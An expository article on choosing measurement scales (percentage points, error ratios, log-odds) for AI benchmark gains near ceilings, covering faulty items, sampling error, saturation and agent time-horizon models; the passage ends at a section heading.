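# Choosing a scale for reporting AI capability gains near benchmark ceilings

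## What a benchmark ceiling does to the size of a gain

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers and outside evaluators use to compare AI models. The score is usually the share of items a model gets right. A model that answers 881 of 1,000 questions correctly scores 88.1%, and its error rate is the other 11.9%. Companies, journalists and governments use these scores to describe how fast AI improves, so they need to say how big a gain is as well as which model scored higher. Near the top of a benchmark, the same result can look trivial, large or steady, depending on how they calculate the gain.

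A share must lie between 0% and 100%, and the usable range is narrower. The floor is the score that guessing alone would give, such as 25% on questions with four options. The ceiling is the highest score that a perfect model could get, which is often below 100% because some answer keys are wrong. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge from 2020, have covered nearly all of this range. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the scores of successive OpenAI models: 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. Lee puts the practical ceiling at about 93%.

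The score rose by 42.5 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but by only 3.8 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. GPT-4 was already less than seven points below the ceiling, so no successor could have gained another 42.5 points, however capable it was. We therefore can't tell from the point gains alone whether progress slowed. The 3.8 points could reflect a small advance in capability or a large one that the ceiling limited to a small gain in score.

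In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, they call it stagnation, since the models may all be stuck at a low score until a new kind of model does better. To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, which is roughly the variation to expect from chance. If the result is R, their index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the gap is zero and drops to about 0.02 when the gap is two standard errors wide. By this method they found saturation in 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks. They acknowledge that some high values may reflect stagnation instead, because the index treats the highest score so far as the ceiling.

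Tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) counts GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as clearly saturated. On its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis has moved GPQA's "Diamond" subset to a list of legacy evaluations. The list also includes the original Humanity's Last Exam, which appeared only in early 2025 and was supposed to be very hard.

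How much a score can still rise also depends on the scoring rule. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which tests a model on the same easy questions many times. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the top twelve models score between 99.3% and 100% if one correct answer among the attempts is enough. If every attempt must be correct, the best model scores 92.4%. These models can therefore gain at most 0.7 points under the lenient rule but at least 7.6 under the strict one.

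### Four ways to state one gain

Write p for the old score and q for the new one, both as proportions between 0 and 1. Four measures of the gain are in common use:

- Percentage-point gain, the new score minus the old one: 100 × (q − p).
- Error ratio, the old error rate divided by the new one: (1 − p) / (1 − q). A value of 2 means that the new model halved the errors.
- Log-odds gain: ln[q / (1 − q)] − ln[p / (1 − p)]. The log-odds of a score, also known as its logit, is the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate.
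- Ability gain: θ_new − θ_old, where θ is the ability estimate that item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, assigns to each AI model.

An ability estimate normally draws on many questions or benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), for instance, gives every AI model a capability number and every benchmark a difficulty number, and assumes that the difference between the two determines the score along an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. With a single benchmark and the usual logistic version of that curve, an ability gain is the log-odds gain in different units. A worked example on one benchmark therefore needs only three columns, without a separate one for ability.

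Suppose that four successive models, A, B, C and D, score 50%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3% on a test with a ceiling of 100% and no benefit from guessing. (The ratios below come from the unrounded scores.)

| Step | Scores | Percentage-point gain | Error ratio | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 50% → 73.1% | 23.1 | 1.86 | 1.0 |
| B to C | 73.1% → 88.1% | 15.0 | 2.26 | 1.0 |
| C to D | 88.1% → 95.3% | 7.2 | 2.51 | 1.0 |

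Progress seems to be slowing when measured in percentage points, since the gain from C to D is less than a third of the gain from A to B. It seems to speed up when measured in error ratios, since B removes 46% of A's errors, C removes 56% of B's, and D removes 60% of C's. The gains are the same size in log-odds because each new model multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, taking them from 1:1 to 2.7:1, then 7.4:1, then 20:1.

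Every column is arithmetically correct, and each corresponds to something a person might care about. If an office gives the models 1,000 tasks and pays a fixed price for every failure, its benefit shrinks with each step, because moving from A to B prevents 231 failures, moving to C another 150, and moving to D only 72 more. But a supervisor who has to step in whenever something goes wrong gains more from each step, since that happens on average every second task with A, about every fourth with B, about every eighth with C, and about every twenty-first with D.

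The steady column is steady only because these scores are evenly spaced along a logistic curve. If models scored 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, the gains would be steady in percentage points, at 5 each time. Their error ratios would be 1.33, 1.5 and 2, and their log-odds gains would be 0.35, 0.46 and 0.75, so both measures would show acceleration.

### Ranking models and sizing the gaps

In all three columns, D beats C, C beats B and B beats A, but the distances between them differ. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) sorted scales by what one can do to their numbers without losing what they represent. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, the numbers give only a ranking, so any order-preserving transformation is harmless, even if it stretches or shrinks the gaps.

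On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts everywhere. Temperature in degrees Celsius is the standard example, because the step from 2 to 3 degrees is the same amount of warming as the step from 4 to 5. The only rescalings that preserve this property have the form x′ = ax + b with a > 0, such as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the zero and the size of the unit are conventions. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which estimates one capability number per AI model from many benchmarks, likewise notes that its scale has an arbitrary origin and unit. This doesn't affect comparisons between intervals, but whether the intervals are really equal depends in large part on the curve that the statistical model assumes.

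The conversion from percentages to log-odds keeps scores in the same order but isn't linear, so it spreads out scores near 0% and 100% more than those in the middle. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a study of how to predict missing benchmark scores, considers raw scores, logarithms, square roots, log-odds and ranks. All five would put models A to D in the same order, but with different gaps between them. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so the study first moves scores slightly away from those values.

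*On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) states the textbook rule that follows from Stevens's scheme, which is to accept only conclusions that stay true under every rescaling the scale permits. If benchmark scores carry only ordinal information about capability, then under this rule we can conclude that D is more capable than B, but not that progress slowed or sped up after C.

A benchmark score has equal intervals as a count of correct answers, but not necessarily as a measure of mathematical skill or general capability. In *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem*, Vaintrob points out that a test's designer may have included many tasks of similar difficulty, so ten points early on and ten points later can reflect very different amounts of progress. Vaintrob's example is FrontierMath, a collection of 300 hard mathematics problems. A 20-point gain there means 60 more solved problems,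 which could reflect a broad advance in mathematics or one new skill that applies to 60 similar problems. Vaintrob concludes that scores like these can loosely rank models but give poor support to claims of a slowdown or a major jump.

Even the ranking of two models by mathematical ability can depend on how much weight the hardest problems get. Vaintrob describes one model that solved about 60% of FrontierMath's easier tiers and 5% of the hardest tier, and another that solved about 40% and 20%.

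Larroulet Philippi argues that the textbook rule can be too strict, because people often know more than the order of scores and less than the exact intervals. Suppose an evaluator had good reason to think that no percentage point on the test represented three or more times as much capability as any other. The 7.2 points from C to D would then represent less than 21.6 of the smallest points, and the 23.1 points from A to B would represent at least 23.1 of them, so the step from A to B would be larger. The evaluator still could not tell from this whether the step from B to C was larger than the step from C to D. Partial knowledge of this kind can support some claims about size, but someone has to have it and defend it. Log-odds exceed the assumed limit in this example, because they make an average point between C and D count for about 3.2 times as much as an average point between A and B.

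### Who has to choose

Developers face this problem whenever they publish a report comparing a new model with the previous one. Akhtar and colleagues counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 such reports from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A developer who gives only the two scores is still, in effect, choosing a scale, since most readers will subtract one from the other.

Evaluators also face the question of size when they combine tests. Artificial Analysis builds its index as a weighted average of different quantities: pass rates, a rate of not guessing wrongly, and Elo ratings (chess-style scores based on head-to-head comparisons). Any such average sets how much of one quantity counts as equal to a given amount of another. Some evaluators avoid the question by claiming less. *Messier* (2026) fits its own ability scale to results from AI agents, compares it with Epoch AI's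 capability index by rank alone, and reports a correlation of 0.84 across 74 models.

Policy staff work with the scales that researchers choose. Slides by the EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the saturation study, list Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, on general-purpose models with systemic risk, among the high-stakes uses of benchmarks. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of scale can affect policy. Researchers often pick metrics because they rank models correctly, they note, but the size of the gaps between scores need not mean much. They compare a leading developer, whose spending on computing grows exponentially, with one on a flat budget, while both benefit from better chips and algorithms. They prove that the gap between the two eventually shrinks to nothing on any measure that has an upper limit and never falls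 as computing grows. If one instead counts the "nines" of reliability (90% is one nine, 99% is two), the leader's advantage keeps growing. This second result rests on a simplified model of how errors arise, while the first needs no such model. Still, a regulator who reads percentages would prepare for many actors to have powerful AI, whereas one who counts nines would prepare for it to be concentrated in a few firms.

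Journalists often choose a scale without naming it. The headline of Martindale (2026), *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, describes the model as "narrowly beating" a rival, which judges the size of the gap without giving a scale. The choice of scale also affects whether progress appears to be slowing. In 2026 the management professor Ethan Mollick fitted exponential curves to several benchmark scores, and the essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* replied that a percentage cannot grow exponentially past 100. It treated GPQA Diamond scores, which had risen from about 12% to about 94%, as a logistic curve and concluded that improvement was slowing. The essay is right about the ceiling, but "slowing" describes the curve in percentage points, and a logistic curve over time is a straight line in log-odds.

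## Finding the real ceiling and the noise before comparing scores

The comparison of models A to D assumed a ceiling of 100%, no benefit from guessing and no sampling error. Few published scores meet all these assumptions. Before choosing a scale, an evaluator needs to estimate the ceiling, which depends on the share of faulty items; the floor, which is the score expected from guessing; and the sampling error, which is how much the scores could have differed with another draw of questions. Near the top of a benchmark, a small mistake about the ceiling can double the apparent size of a gain.

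### How many items are faulty

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each of the test's 57 subjects. The experts looked for unclear questions, questions with no correct option or more than one, and wrong answer keys. The researchers estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. The share varies a lot by subject and was 57% in virology.

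The ceiling is 1 − f × (1 − m), where f is the share of faulty questions and m is the share of those on which a perfect model matches the key anyway. With f at about 6.5%, the ceiling is 93.5% if m is zero and 95.1% if m is a quarter. Assuming that m is zero is too strict, because a perfect model can match a faulty key by chance. For example, if two options are correct and the key accepts only one, the model has an even chance of choosing that one. Real models can also match a faulty key because they memorized it. In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found cases where models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones.

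SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in real Python software, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February audit of 138 of these tasks (27.6%), which found serious flaws in 59.4% of those audited. The most common flaw was that the tests rejected working solutions because the tests required a detail missing from the task description, such as a particular function name.

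The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. That is 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If the other 418 are sound, the ceiling is 83.6%, and the best score at the time, 80.9%, was less than three points below it. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it used a detail from the software's release notes that the tests required but the task description omitted. A model that solved those 31 tasks and the other 418 would score 89.8%, but partly by relying on memory.

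OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. If broken tasks were impossible to pass, the ceiling would be about 70%, but the best model had passed 80.3%. One reason is that some broken tasks are too easy, since their tests check so little that incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, and named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Counting every task with weak tests as passable still puts the ceiling at only about 75%, so either the reviewers were too strict or models passed a good number of tasks with other faults. In both cases, the share of broken tasks is a poor estimate of how far the ceiling is below 100%.

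Early estimates of the share of faulty problems can also be far too low. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be conservative. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The June update addressed errors in 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, which left 338.

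### Finding bad items from the pattern of answers

Checking thousands of hard questions by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have started to use models' answers to decide which ones to check. Stronger models should get a sound question right more often than weaker ones, so if the reverse happens, the answer key may be wrong. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) flagged questions whose results correlated unusually weakly or negatively with results on the rest of the test. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed that up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty.

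Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used answers from 114 models to about 21,000 items to fit a curve for each item showing the chance of a correct answer at each level of ability. Each curve has its own floor and ceiling. They fitted it twice, with the ceiling at 100% and then at zero. If the second version fits better, stronger models are less likely to give the official answer, and the method flags the item. It flagged 874 items, about 5% of those it could analyze, and 81% of these had a wrong key or no single defensible answer. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding the ambiguous ones, 95% had wrong keys.

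Most of the judgments behind these precision figures came from another AI model, GPT-5.4, because there were too many items to review by hand. The method also can't distinguish a wrong answer key from a hard question on which the strong models all choose the same wrong option, so Land and Bikel treat a flag as a reason to review an item, not as proof that the key is wrong. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, they flagged 6 of 165 questions. If all six keys are wrong and a perfect model never matches them, the ceiling is about 96.4%. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is 96.3%, from GPT-6 Astra.

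The flagged items can also help detect a model that has learned the answer key. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores other models' answers, matched 78% of the apparently wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel consider this consistent with contamination (test material in the training data), but they could not inspect the training data to confirm it.

### Correcting for the ceiling and the floor

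Write c for the floor and d for the ceiling, both as proportions, with p and q again the old and new scores. The corrected measures are:

- Error ratio: (d − p) / (d − q), which counts only the errors that a perfect model would avoid.
- Log-odds of a score p: ln[(p − c) / (d − p)]. The log-odds gain is this quantity at q minus its value at p.

The second formula inverts the curve that Land and Bikel fit to single items. Here it treats the whole benchmark as one item. With c = 0 and d = 1, it becomes the ordinary log-odds. For a test with four options per question, c is 0.25.

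The table shows a rise from 90% to 92% on such a test under four assumptions about the ceiling.

| Assumed ceiling | Error ratio | Log-odds gain, with a 25% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 95.1% | 1.65 | 0.53 |
| 93.5% | 2.33 | 0.88 |
| 93% | 3.00 | 1.13 |

The gain is two percentage points in every row. The new model removed a fifth of the errors if the ceiling is 100%, but two thirds of the avoidable errors if the ceiling is 93%. Lowering the ceiling by half a point, from 93.5% to 93%, raises the error ratio from 2.33 to 3.

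Nobody knows MMLU's ceiling to within half a point. If we treat the 5,700 rechecked questions as a simple random sample, the 6.49% estimate has a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way. That margin alone allows an error ratio from about 1.9 to 3.3, and we also don't know how often a perfect model would match a wrong answer key. Evaluators should therefore report the ratio for a range of plausible ceilings. If a score is above the estimated ceiling, as on SWE-Bench Pro, the formulas give a negative ratio or no answer, and the evaluator should recheck the ceiling estimate.

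The floor hardly matters near the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, including the floor changes the log-odds gain for a rise from 90% to 92% by less than 0.01. It matters a lot for weak models, where a rise from 30% to 35% is a gain of 0.23 log-odds without the floor and 0.77 with it.

Faulty questions can put models in the wrong order, and neither formula can fix this because both preserve the order of the scores. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but second after a revision dealt with the invalid questions. Anyone with the answers to individual questions should remove the faulty ones and rescore every model, which also brings the ceiling close to 100%.

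### Sampling error in points and in log-odds

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its designers could have asked. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses this idea to estimate how precisely a score measures the underlying skill. For n independent questions, each right or wrong, the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of p. In log-odds, the standard error is approximately 1/√(np(1 − p)).

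On a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the standard error falls from 3.6 points at a score of 50% to 1.5 points at 95%. In log-odds, it rises from 0.14 to 0.33. A model at 95% gets about ten questions wrong, so one more or fewer changes its number of errors by about a tenth. Correcting for a ceiling below 100% increases the standard error in log-odds further. With a ceiling of 96.4% and a floor of 25%, it reaches about 1.1 at a score of 95%, even if we know the ceiling exactly.

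These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which needs a large sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that the usual confidence intervals were too narrow. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which each take a few lines of code.

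When two models answer the same questions, Miller advises computing the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences. Suppose an old model gets 178 of 198 questions right and a new one gets 188, a gain of 5.1 points. Treating the scores as two separate samples gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the gain, and the 95% interval just includes zero. If the new model fixed 12 of the old model's errors and made 2 new ones, the paired standard error is 1.9 points, and the interval runs from about 1.4 to 8.7. If it instead fixed all 20 old errors and made 10 new ones, the totals are the same, but the paired standard error is 2.7 points and the interval includes zero. A reader who sees only the two percentages can't tell these cases apart, so developers should publish the paired result.

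Asking each question several times reduces the standard error less than it seems to. If a model answers 198 questions ten times each and scores 95%, applying the standard error formula to all 1,980 answers gives 0.5 points. But if the model succeeds and fails on the same questions every time, the ten runs contain no more information than one, and the standard error is still 1.5 points. Miller splits the variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers, and repetition reduces only the second. Averaging each question's answers before computing the standard error across questions corrects the problem.

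Related questions cause the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Such mistakes seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40 to 60%. Free tools such as *evalci* (2026) now handle both paired and grouped data.

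### Perfect scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a score of 100% on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges. Anthropic ran 35 of them, ten times each. With no failed attempts, the log-odds are infinite, and so is the error ratio against any earlier model that made errors. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which Bowyer and colleagues single out as plainly wrong, since 35 challenges can't establish that a model never fails.

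A perfect score supports an upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate is e, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% confidence bound is the value of e at which this chance drops to 5%. With n = 35 the bound is 8.2%, and with n = 350 it is 0.85%.

The bound based on all 350 trials applies to how often the model would fail if it repeated these same 35 challenges. For other challenges of the same kind, the sample size is only 35, because the model would probably fail all ten attempts at a challenge beyond its abilities. A safety evaluator usually cares about new challenges and should use the 8.2% bound. Even this bound assumes that the 35 are a fair sample, although Anthropic left out five others because of limits in its infrastructure.

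To get a finite log-odds value, statisticians often add half a success and half a failure to the counts. With s successes and f failures, the corrected value is ln[(s + 0.5)/(f + 0.5)]. With no failures, this gives 4.3 for 35 successes and 6.6 for 350. The gap of 2.3 comes entirely from how one counts the same runs. The value also depends on how much one adds. The Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend in effect adds one to each count, and using one instead of a half in the formula gives 3.6 for 35 successes.

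The half-count correction is therefore useful for putting a perfect score on a chart, as long as we apply it to every model on the chart, but we can't use it to measure how large the last gain was. For a score of 35 out of 35, the Bayesian 95% interval is 90.3% to 99.9%, or 2.2 to 7.3 in log-odds, which is more informative than any single corrected value.

### Saturation, stagnation and the choice of error bar

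The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues also depends on the standard error of the gap between the best and fifth-best models. They replace the number of questions in the ordinary formula with its square root, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results. A test with 198 questions then counts as having about 14.

Suppose the best model on such a test scores 96.3% and the fifth-best 95%. The index is 0.97 with their standard error, which they class as very high saturation, but 0.67 with the ordinary one, which is only moderate. In their own check, switching to the ordinary formula barely changed the order of the 60 benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same class. The index is therefore good for ranking benchmarks by saturation, but the count of 29 saturated benchmarks depends much more on the chosen formula than the ranking does.

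Across the 60 benchmarks, age and size predicted saturation best. Larger tests were less saturated. Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so the evidence is limited.

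Auditing the items helps to separate saturation from stagnation, which the index alone can't do. If the top models cluster at 92% and about 6.5% of the items are faulty, the models have little left to gain. If they cluster at 40% on a test with few faulty items, most of the range is still open. According to the slides on the study, Akhtar and colleagues give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation that a new kind of model ended.

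### When to drop a benchmark

Rescaling makes sense when the remaining gap to the ceiling is clearly wider than the uncertainty about the ceiling and the sampling error. Otherwise, an error ratio or a log-odds gain mostly reflects a guess about the ceiling or a handful of questions. For example, the top three models on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* score 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, so first and third place are one or two questions apart. An evaluator would need about 3,300 questions to separate 95% from 96% without comparing the models question by question. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models, and Anthropic considers Cybench no longer informative enough about its best models.

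Contamination is a reason to drop a benchmark even when scores are still below the ceiling, because changing the scale can't separate skill from memorization. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some SWE-bench Verified tasks or their solutions, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

A benchmark whose only problem is faulty items should be repaired if someone can correct them and the questions have stayed out of training data. Epoch AI did this with FrontierMath, whose problems are unpublished. After a repair, earlier models can be compared with new ones only if the evaluator rescores them on the corrected set.

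A test that no longer separates the best models can still be useful for weaker ones, as long as they haven't trained on its answers. A rise from 50% to 60% gives an error ratio of 1.25 if the ceiling is 100% and 1.30 if it is 93.5%.

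## Percentage points, error ratios and log-odds

Suppose a model improves from 50% to 60% on one test and from 97% to 98.5% on another. Both tests have a ceiling of 100%, and guessing doesn't raise scores on either, so the plain formulas apply without the corrections for faulty items. The table shows these two gains and two others. The success ratio is the new score divided by the old one.

| Rise | Percentage-point gain | Success ratio | Error ratio | Log-odds gain |
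|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 60% | 10 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 0.41 |
| 97% → 98.5% | 1.5 | 1.015 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| 90% → 95% | 5 | 1.056 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| 5% → 10% | 5 | 2.00 | 1.056 | 0.75 |

The rise from 50% to 60% is almost seven times as large as the rise from 97% to 98.5% when measured in percentage points, but smaller when measured in error ratios or log-odds. Which rise matters more depends on what people will use the models for.

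### Percentage points and a fixed number of attempts

Suppose a user makes N attempts, each success brings a benefit v, and each failure causes a loss c. Replacing a model that scores p with one that scores q improves the expected result by N × (q − p) × (v + c). This improvement depends on the difference between the scores, not on the starting point, so a rise from 5% to 10% is worth as much as a rise from 90% to 95%. Both bring five more successes per hundred attempts. Likewise, if criminals make a fixed number of attempts with a model's help and every success does the same damage, the expected extra damage is proportional to the percentage-point gain.

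Percentage points mislead when people change how they use a model as it improves. Suppose an unnoticed mistake costs an office $20, and a check that catches every mistake costs $1. If we ignore the cost of redoing failed work, checking saves money whenever the error rate is above 5%. A rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% then saves nothing, because unchecked mistakes would still cost an average of $1 per task, the same as checking. A rise from 95% to 99% lets the office stop checking and cuts its cost per task from $1 to 20 cents, so the smaller gain in points is worth more. Attackers may also make more attempts as models improve, in which case the gain in points understates the extra harm.

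Percentage points are also easy to confuse with percentages of the old score. When a model goes from 90% to 95%, its errors halve and its successes rise by 5.6%. When it goes from 5% to 10%, its successes double but its errors fall by 5.3%. A company could truthfully advertise either number, so anyone who reports a ratio should say whether it compares successes or errors, and give the old and new scores. A later section covers experiments on how readers interpret such ratios.

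### Error ratios and long chains of steps

The error ratio is a natural measure of reliability because halving the error rate doubles the average amount of work between failures. It is especially suitable for jobs in which a single failure ruins the result. If such a job has n steps, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 100-step job therefore succeeds 37% of the time if each step has a 99% chance of success, and 61% of the time if each has a 99.5% chance.

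| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Number of steps with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

Halving the errors roughly doubles the length of job that a model can finish at a given success rate, whether the starting point is 90% or 99%. The exact multiplier is ln(p) / ln(q), where p is the old success rate and q is the new one, and it is close to the error ratio when errors are rare. It is 2.02 for a rise from 97% to 98.5%, and 1.36 for a rise from 50% to 60%, somewhat more than the error ratio of 1.25.

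A user whose jobs always have 100 steps needs the percentage-point gain for whole jobs rather than single steps. This is the difference between the two models' values of pⁿ. Going from 90% to 95% per step raises the success rate of the whole job by 0.6 points, while going from 99% to 99.5% raises it by 24 points, although both changes halve the per-step error rate.

The calculation depends on how failures are distributed. An erratic agent that fails at random on 1% of steps scores 99%, and so does a consistent agent that always fails on one kind of step in a hundred and never on the others. If each job consists of 100 randomly chosen steps, both agents finish about 37% of jobs. If each job repeats a single kind of step 100 times, the erratic agent still finishes 37%, but the consistent agent finishes 99%. Real agents seem to fall in between. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation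 and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at agents that attempted the same software task several times. If a task's length alone determined the chance of success and the attempts were independent, about 60% of these sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

The calculation also leaves out recovery. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices 90% of its errors and retries those steps once. Its effective error rate falls to about 0.11% per step, and it finishes about 90% of 100-step jobs. With half the original error rate but no recovery, it would finish only 61%. A single-step test that doesn't let the agent check its work can't measure this difference.

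Error ratios are a poor measure of gains on hard tests and on very easy ones. When a model's score rises from 1% to 10%, it succeeds ten times as often, but its error rate only falls from 99% to 90%, a ratio of 1.1. A rise from 99.8% to 99.9% halves the errors but prevents only one failure in a thousand attempts.

### Ord's constant-hazard account

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the chain calculation to data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time the task would take a human. Ord proposed that an agent's hazard, its chance of failing during each minute of that time, is constant. If so, the success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% time horizon, and h works like a radioactive half-life.

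This pattern would arise if a task consisted of many subtasks and the agent had to get all of them right. Doubling the task's length would then square the success rate. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The account also predicts how much the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. The horizon at success rate p is ln(p) / ln(q) times the horizon at success rate q, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the formula gives a 99% horizon of 52 seconds and a 99.9% horizon of about 5 seconds.

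Ord also pointed out that the constant-hazard account can explain why METR found nearly the same doubling time for the 50% horizon (212 days) and the 80% horizon (213 days). If the hazard is constant within each task but halves every seven months as new models come out, the horizon at every success rate doubles in the same seven months. The matching doubling times are weak evidence for a constant hazard within tasks, though, because any success curve that keeps its shape and stretches along the task-length axis as models improve would also give equal doubling times.

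The constant-hazard account didn't fit humans well. In METR's data, people had a 50% success rate at about 1.5 hours. A constant hazard therefore predicts 6.25% at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the graph mixed people of different ability.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the assumption of a constant hazard for AI agents too. A new analysis had fitted the Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^k), in which s sets the time scale and k determines whether the hazard falls (k below 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k above 1). The estimates of k were around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans, and significantly below 1 for every agent. With k = 0.6, an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon has a 99% horizon of about 3 seconds, compared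 with 52 seconds under a constant hazard. METR's curve, which is logistic in the logarithm of task length, fits slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that nobody knows the 99% horizons with any confidence.

A curve can flatten out because tasks differ in difficulty, even if agents don't get more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but half of the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 100 minutes. At a length of 100 minutes, its average success rate is 25%, nearly all of it from the tasks with the longer half-life. At 200 minutes it is 12.5%. Doubling the length halves the success rate, whereas the same constant hazard on every task would cut it to a quarter. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no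 curve of the kinds METR and Ord fitted can rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however precisely one measures the curve.

If the hazard on a task is constant, the chance that two independent attempts both succeed equals the chance that one attempt succeeds on a task twice as long. This also holds for averages over a mix of easier and harder tasks. In the example, two attempts at 100-minute tasks both succeed 12.5% of the time, the same rate as one attempt at 200 minutes. If the hazard rises as the agent works, doubling the task length lowers the success rate more than requiring a second success does.

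Zhao ran this comparison on METR's data. For the five most capable models in METR's first release, requiring two successes was equivalent, in the median case, to making the task only about 1.3 times as long. All five estimates pointed to a hazard that was neither constant nor falling on average. In the second release, the main analysis gave the same result for nine of ten leading models, but the result held for none of them when Zhao used only tasks whose length came from timing people. The results also depend on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that attempts are independent and that the mix of difficulties doesn't change with task length. Even if these assumptions hold, a task that takes people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an AI, without any change in reliability during the task.

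Human minutes are not a uniform unit of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty vary freely with task length across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. If the chance of failure per human minute were constant, an agent that succeeds on 95% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of 30-minute tasks. So the formula pⁿ is reliable for a job whose steps resemble the tested ones and fail independently. For long tasks of a different kind, evaluators should measure success directly instead of inferring it from scores on short tasks.

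### How log-odds treat successes and failures alike

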